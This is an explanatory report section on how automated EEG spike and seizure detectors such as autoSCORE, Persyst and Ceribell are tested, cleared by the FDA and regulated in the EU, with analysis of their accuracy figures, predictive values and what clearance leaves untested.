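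Adjustable thresholds let a hospital adapt a detector to its own use, but they can lead clinicians to trust it more than they should. Readers who are tired of false positives will raise the threshold, and the software will seem better because more of its marks are right. In Liverpool, Persyst's low-sensitivity setting made far fewer false positives than the default, but it missed more than half of the recordings with spikes. A hospital should recheck what the detector misses whenever it changes the setting.

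A calibrated probability gives a reader more information than a plain mark. ProtoEEG-kNN was trained on the share of experts who saw a spike, so a result of 0.4 means that experts would probably disagree. That is useful to know before writing a report that could lead to years of medication. But the probability is an estimate of how experts would vote, not of whether the patient has epilepsy, and hospitals would still have to check it on their own patients.

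Users also need to know how a company built and tested its software. McLaren and colleagues note that SPaRCNet was trained for intensive care, while SCORE-AI is meant for routine recordings. A doctor who didn't know this might trust either one in a setting it wasn't designed for. Nascimento and Westover also want the medical community to be able to understand and audit the programs themselves. Few clinicians would have time to inspect a network's code, so most would benefit more from a plain account of the patients, equipment and seizure types in the training and test data, with separate results for each group. A company could publish this without revealing its algorithm.

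## What evidence do regulators and professional bodies ask for?

Companies publish some information about how they tested their detectors because regulators ask for it before a detector goes on sale. In the United States, most detectors reach the market through a submission called a 510(k). FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* page describes this as a way to show that a device is as safe and effective as ("substantially equivalent" to) one already legally sold, called the predicate.

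According to an archived FDA page, a new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, the older device it is compared with. It must also have the same technology, or the company must show that the different technology is at least as safe and effective. The FDA does not inspect the company's facilities before clearance. Because clearance depends on this comparison, a company can obtain it without showing that patients do better with the software than without it.

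US regulations cover EEG detectors under 21 CFR 882.1400 rather than in a separate entry. According to the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rules, this section covers machines that record the brain's electrical activity through two or more electrodes. These are class II devices, the middle of three risk classes. The FDA files detectors under the product code OMB, for software that marks spikes, seizures and similar events to help people review long recordings. The FDA's *TPLC* page, which tracks products after sale, lists 14 clearances under this code from six companies.

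The FDA can clear a device as equivalent to an earlier one, called its predicate, so clearances can form a chain. In November 2025 it cleared Ceribell's infant software as equivalent to the company's software for patients aged one and over. It had cleared that earlier software as equivalent to Ceribell's Pocket EEG Device. Innolitics' *Retrospective inpatient EEG databases (ICU and EMU)* lists Persyst 13 as the Pocket EEG Device's predicate, along with a test on 60 adults at two sites. FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions*, a draft guidance, says a company may need new clinical data when the patients or the technology change. But each device only has to match its predicate, so the process doesn't require detectors to improve.

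### The autoSCORE file

The summary that the FDA (2024) published when it cleared autoSCORE is unusually detailed. Holberg EEG, the manufacturer, tested the software in five parts. All of them used stored recordings that had played no part in building it:

| Part | EEGs | Reference standard | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,850 from one centre | One of nine experts per EEG, in routine care | Experts |
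| 2 | 100 from several centres | Consensus of 11 experts | Experts |
| 3 | The same 100 | The same consensus | encevis |
| 4 | 58 from four centres | Majority of three experts | encevis and Persyst 13 |
| 5 | 1,315 from two centres | One of 15 experts per EEG, in routine care | Experts |

The experts in parts 1 and 5 knew the patient's clinical history, while those in parts 2 to 4 knew only age and sex. No part comes close to the standard Westover and colleagues proposed in 2017. Parts 1 and 5 have enough recordings but only one expert per recording, and part 2 has enough experts but only 100 recordings.

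*Evaluation of autoSCORE* (2022), an ISRCTN trial registry entry, covers the 100-EEG study. Holberg funded the study, and the researchers registered it a week after finishing it. They had fixed the algorithm and its thresholds before the study, so they could not choose a threshold to suit the results. All their outcomes measured accuracy.

The clearance also limits how clinicians may use the software. It covers scalp recordings from patients older than three months, but not recordings from intensive care or newborn units. Holberg had not validated the first version for home recordings. Clinicians may not use the software to detect seizures or provide a diagnosis, and they must review the EEG and reach their own conclusion.

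Holberg's results show that PPV depends strongly on how common the abnormality is among the patients tested. In part 2, experts found focal epileptiform activity (spikes from one area of the brain) in 23 percent of the EEGs, and 65 percent of autoSCORE's positive results for it were correct. In part 1, 4.3 percent of the EEGs had such activity, and PPV fell to 36 percent, or about 130 correct results and 230 wrong ones. This drop came despite higher specificity in part 1, at 95 percent compared with 88 percent. With the sensitivity and specificity from part 2, PPV in part 1 would have been 22 percent.

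autoSCORE also missed more in the large parts than in the small one. Its sensitivity for focal epileptiform activity was 74 percent in part 2, 67 percent in part 5 and 63 percent in part 1. A hospital that used it to clear recordings could therefore miss about a third of those in which a reader would have reported focal spikes, unless the software flagged them for another abnormality.

AutoSCORE was less sensitive in younger patients. In part 1, it recognised 85 percent of abnormal EEGs in adults but 72 percent in patients under 22. Holberg notes that low prevalence may have affected the result for the younger group, but low prevalence does not lower sensitivity unless the abnormalities are also harder to see. The gap was similar in part 5, at 91 percent in adults and 80 percent in the younger group.

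### How did the older devices do?

AutoSCORE produces a result for the whole recording, so to compare it with encevis and Persyst, Holberg counted a recording as positive for either of those products if that product placed at least one spike mark in it.

| Test set | Device | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 EEGs | autoSCORE | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| 58 EEGs | encevis | 100% | 10.7% | 54.5% |
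| 58 EEGs | Persyst 13 | 100% | 3.6% | 52.6% |
| 100 EEGs | autoSCORE | 90.0% | 87.1% | 75.0% |
| 100 EEGs | encevis | 96.7% | 27.2% | 36.3% |

Thirty of the 58 EEGs contained spikes. Persyst marked 57 of the 58 and encevis marked 55, so a positive result from either program was little help in determining whether a recording contained spikes. A program that marked every recording would have had a positive predictive value of 51.7 percent.

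The rule is unfair to the older devices, because their makers did not design them to classify whole recordings, as Holberg acknowledges. A reader is also supposed to check the marks, and doing so greatly raised specificity in the hybrid-reading experiment by Kural and colleagues. Encevis is cleared only for adults, and 13 of the 58 patients were under 22. This does not explain its result, because its specificity was still only 17 percent in the adults alone.

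Comparing individual marks is fairer and makes the gap much smaller. On the same 58 EEGs, 39 percent of autoSCORE's spike marks matched the experts' consensus, compared with 26 percent of encevis's, according to Innolitics' *autoSCORE (V 2.0.0)*, a copy of the file for the second version. The confidence intervals overlap. AutoSCORE's large advantage in the table therefore comes mostly from how it combines its findings into one result for the recording.

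The comparison also shows that the standard for equivalence can be low, since a new detector could match these predicates while producing false positives in most spike-free recordings. AutoSCORE did much better than that, but a buyer can learn this only from the figures, because the FDA calls every cleared device "substantially equivalent".

### What changed in version 2

Version 2 uses the same AI model. In April 2025 the FDA extended its use to long-term monitoring and home recordings. Patients must be at least two years old if the recording lasts more than four hours. The software divides these recordings into segments of two to four hours and reports how many segments contain each type of abnormality.

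Holberg tested autoSCORE on 40 hospital and 40 home recordings, using the consensus of three experts as the reference. It chose mostly abnormal recordings, 68 of the 80. The PPV for "abnormal" was 97 percent, but calling every recording abnormal would have given 85 percent. Specificity was 83 percent, but this is 10 of only 12 normal recordings, with a confidence interval of 58 to 100 percent. Of the 15 recordings that autoSCORE called normal, five were abnormal.

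Holberg concludes that positive predictive value (PPV) was similar in the two versions despite the different mix of recordings. But prevalence was higher in the version 2 recordings, so PPV should have risen clearly if the software worked equally well. For focal epileptiform activity, version 2 had a specificity of 80 percent, compared with 88 percent for the first version in part 2. At the earlier prevalence of 23 percent, version 2 would have had a PPV of about 54 percent instead of 65 percent. The samples are too small to establish a real decline, and long recordings contain more sleep and movement, which give the software more chances to make mistakes.

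For individual marks, Holberg made positive predictive value the acceptance criterion because clinicians generally consider false positives worse than misses. Three experts reviewed each mark from the first 36 minutes of a segment, and a mark counted as correct if at least two accepted it. By this standard, 705 of 1,375 spike marks (51 percent) were correct. This figure may be too high, because the experts were judging marks the software had already placed. In a separate comparison, only 16 percent of all autoSCORE's marks overlapped with marks experts had placed themselves. That figure is certainly too low, because experts do not mark every abnormality in a recording of several hours.

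The probabilities the software attaches to its marks are more useful. Marks with a probability of 90 to 100 percent were correct 83 percent of the time, and those between 50 and 60 percent were correct 44 percent of the time. The probabilities were somewhat too high even on recordings that were mostly abnormal, and would probably be further off on ordinary recordings, where true abnormalities are rarer.

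Holberg states that an incorrect result may lead to "minor injury". This assumes that the reader catches serious mistakes. A mistaken diagnosis of epilepsy is not a minor injury, and the version 2 file itself cites two papers on the harm of over-reading.

### A seizure detector for comparison

The FDA cleared Ceribell's seizure software on the same day as autoSCORE version 2. Ceribell's file is the simpler of the two and in some ways the stronger. The company used recordings from 1,701 patients in acute care and did not select them by content. Three neurologists read each recording without seeing the software's output, and at least two had to agree that a seizure had occurred.

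Ceribell also published its acceptance criteria for the software. At each level of seizure burden, the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity had to be at least 70 percent, and the upper end for false positives could be at most 0.446 per hour, or 10.7 per 24 hours. The company set these criteria for this product. They are not a general FDA limit, and the file gives no reason for the values.

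The software met both limits easily. It detected 94 percent of episodes with a burden of at least 10 percent, with 0.18 false positives per hour, or about 4 per 24 hours. At a burden of at least 90 percent, it detected 64 of 68 episodes, with about one false positive per 24 hours. False positives were twice as frequent in children under 12 as in adults. The file does not give a PPV, which a nurse or doctor would need to know how far to trust an alert.

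Ceribell tested its infant software on 713 patients against the same limits, but the software had to meet them only in the group as a whole, whereas the earlier software had to meet them in every age group. The infant software would have failed that stricter requirement in babies recorded at 25 to 36 weeks after the mother's last period. At the lowest burden level, the upper end of the interval for false positives in these babies was 0.458 per hour, just above the limit. At the highest level, the software detected six of eight episodes, and the lower end of the interval for sensitivity was 60 percent. Eight episodes are too few to judge reliably how well the software works in these babies, but the clearance includes them.

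Some clearances come with no public test results. For Persyst 15, the company filed a "statement" rather than a summary, according to 510k Database's *K252160 Persyst 15 EEG Review and Analysis Software (Persyst 15 (P15))*. The FDA published the software's permitted uses, but a hospital has to ask the company for the test results. The permitted uses are also hard to reconcile. One component is "indicated for the diagnosis" of electrographic status epilepticus in adults, but according to the last item listed, the device provides no diagnostic conclusion. The component is probably meant to contribute to a clinician's diagnosis, since it is described as one input among several.

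### European rules

In the European Union, a detector must comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before sale. The manufacturer must provide a clinical evaluation and keep collecting data on safety and performance once the product is in use.

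The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, published by the law firm, explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if it needs a notified body's assessment. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists the main duties for high-risk systems as risk and quality management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and conformity assessment. Logging and human oversight could be particularly useful for an EEG detector because they would help a hospital find out which of the detector's marks its readers had accepted.

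These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. It set two new dates, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in areas such as employment and education;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation.

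FEDIL's table lists medical devices in the second group, so the high-risk duties apply to EEG detectors from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original date. Detectors already on the market by then may be exempt until their design changes significantly.

Manufacturers had hoped for more than a delay. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* reports that machinery received an exemption from direct application of the AI Act but medical devices did not. Devices remain subject to both the Act and the medical device rules, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, an industry association. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework, so the duties that apply in 2028 could still change if the proposal becomes law.

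### Updating a cleared detector

Retraining a detector can improve it but can also introduce new mistakes. In the US, a company normally needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA has separate guidance on when a software change requires one.

A new submission for every retraining would be slow, so US law allows a company to agree on future changes with the FDA in advance. The company submits a predetermined change control plan, and changes that follow the plan need no new clearance. In its December 2024 final guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA asks companies to describe the changes, provide a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

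Ceribell has such a plan, which lets it add training data and optimise the algorithm. It must test each new version on independent recordings against the established acceptance criteria, update the manual and tell customers. AutoSCORE version 2 has no such plan, according to the 510k Database, and its model is locked, so it does not learn from the recordings it analyses.

Ceribell's plan is a sensible compromise, but its safeguards depend on the acceptance criteria. If these are the limits used for clearance, an update could more than double the software's current rate of 0.18 false positives per hour at the lowest burden level and still stay under the limit of 0.446. The plan is meant for changes that improve the software, and Ceribell has no obvious reason to release a worse version, but an update might raise sensitivity and also cause more false alarms. A ward that had tested the old version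 would then be relying on out-of-date results, so hospitals should repeat at least part of their local test after each update.

### Standards from professional bodies

Regulators compare a detector with an older one or with fixed limits. Researchers have also proposed standards for study quality. In *Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices*, Beniczky and Ryvlin (2018) grade studies from phase 0 to phase 4 based on the patients, the recordings, the analysis and alarms, and the reference standard.

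A phase 0 study can use stored recordings to show that an idea might work, as *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy* explains. Phase 2 studies use better data but often analyse it afterwards, sometimes with several thresholds. This makes it easy to pick the threshold that happens to suit those recordings. For phase 3, Jeppesen and colleagues list eight requirements:

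- at least 20 patients with seizures;
- at least 30 recorded seizures;
- a dedicated device;
- continuous measurement;
- more than one centre;
- an algorithm and threshold fixed in advance;
- detection in real time;
- video-EEG as the reference standard.

Phase 4 tests whether the device is practical and useful in patients' everyday lives.

Of the 28 studies that Beniczky and colleagues included in their guideline on wearables, only four reached phase 3 or 4. Three were counted as phase 3 and two as phase 4, with one counted as both. Most participants in the phase 4 studies had severe epilepsy and lived in residential care, so the results may not apply to people living independently.

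Even the phase 3 requirements are modest. A device that detected 27 of 30 seizures would have a measured sensitivity of 90 percent, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73 to 98 percent. The requirements also set no minimum recording time, and a short study can give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate.

Ceribell's test of 1,701 patients is far larger than phase 3 requires, but it would not qualify because the company ran the software on stored recordings and the experts judged the EEG without video. Using stored recordings matters most for delay and the staff's response, which only a live test, such as the newborn trial of ANSeR, can measure.

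Later work has concentrated on wearables. In *Wearable devices for seizure detection* (2021), Böttcher, Viana and colleagues set out research methods for these devices on behalf of an international study group, and the American Epilepsy Society's 2026 statement covers non-invasive alarms. Neither is a standard for spike detectors in routine EEG. The closest equivalent is still the 2017 proposal by Westover and colleagues, which comes from three researchers rather than a professional society. A phased standard for spike detectors could start with tests on stored recordings, continue with tests on consecutive patients at new hospitals, and end with a comparison of readers with and without the software.

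### What clearance leaves untested

Users of autoSCORE have to review every recording, but Holberg did not test whether the software's marks make that review faster or more accurate. None of the five parts of the autoSCORE study measured reading time or had readers use the marks to interpret an EEG. In the version 2 test, the software placed an average of about 54 spike marks in each segment of two to four hours. At that rate, a 24-hour recording would have 320 to 650 marks, well above the earlier break-even estimate of 234. The time lost might be smaller than this suggests, because the test recordings had unusually many abnormalities and readers can begin with the most probable marks, but a timed comparison would be needed to find out.

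A company can also get clearance without showing that its detector leads to better treatment, fewer misdiagnoses or fewer injuries. In the professional guideline, Beniczky and colleagues consider it uncertain whether alarms from even the best-tested wearables meaningfully benefit patients.

Clearance also doesn't show how well the software will perform on a particular hospital's patients. Ceribell reports "acceptable variation" between sites but publishes no figures for each site. An average over many hospitals can hide poor performance at one where electrodes are often loose or most patients are elderly. Once the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, European hospitals will have to monitor how these systems perform in use. US clearance places no similar requirement on hospitals.

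Performance can also drift over time. A locked model gives the same output for the same signal, but the signals change when a hospital buys new amplifiers or starts accepting different patients. Companies must report serious incidents to the FDA, but these reports are a poor way to notice drift. The FDA's page lists 33 reports for detectors between 2022 and 2025. Most are about physical faults such as cracks and breaks, and only three are classed as software or application problems. The reports don't show how often detectors make mistakes, because nobody would report a false mark that a reader had dismissed. A missed spike is even less likely to be reported, because usually nobody knows about it.

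A hospital can watch for drift by tracking the share of recordings that the detector marks. In Liverpool, Persyst's default setting marked 45 percent. With 100 recordings a month, chance alone would move this share by up to about 10 percentage points in most months, so a fall to 25 percent would deserve attention. Such a fall could mean that the detector has begun to miss spikes or that the patients have changed. To find out which, someone would have to read a random sample of the unmarked recordings in full.
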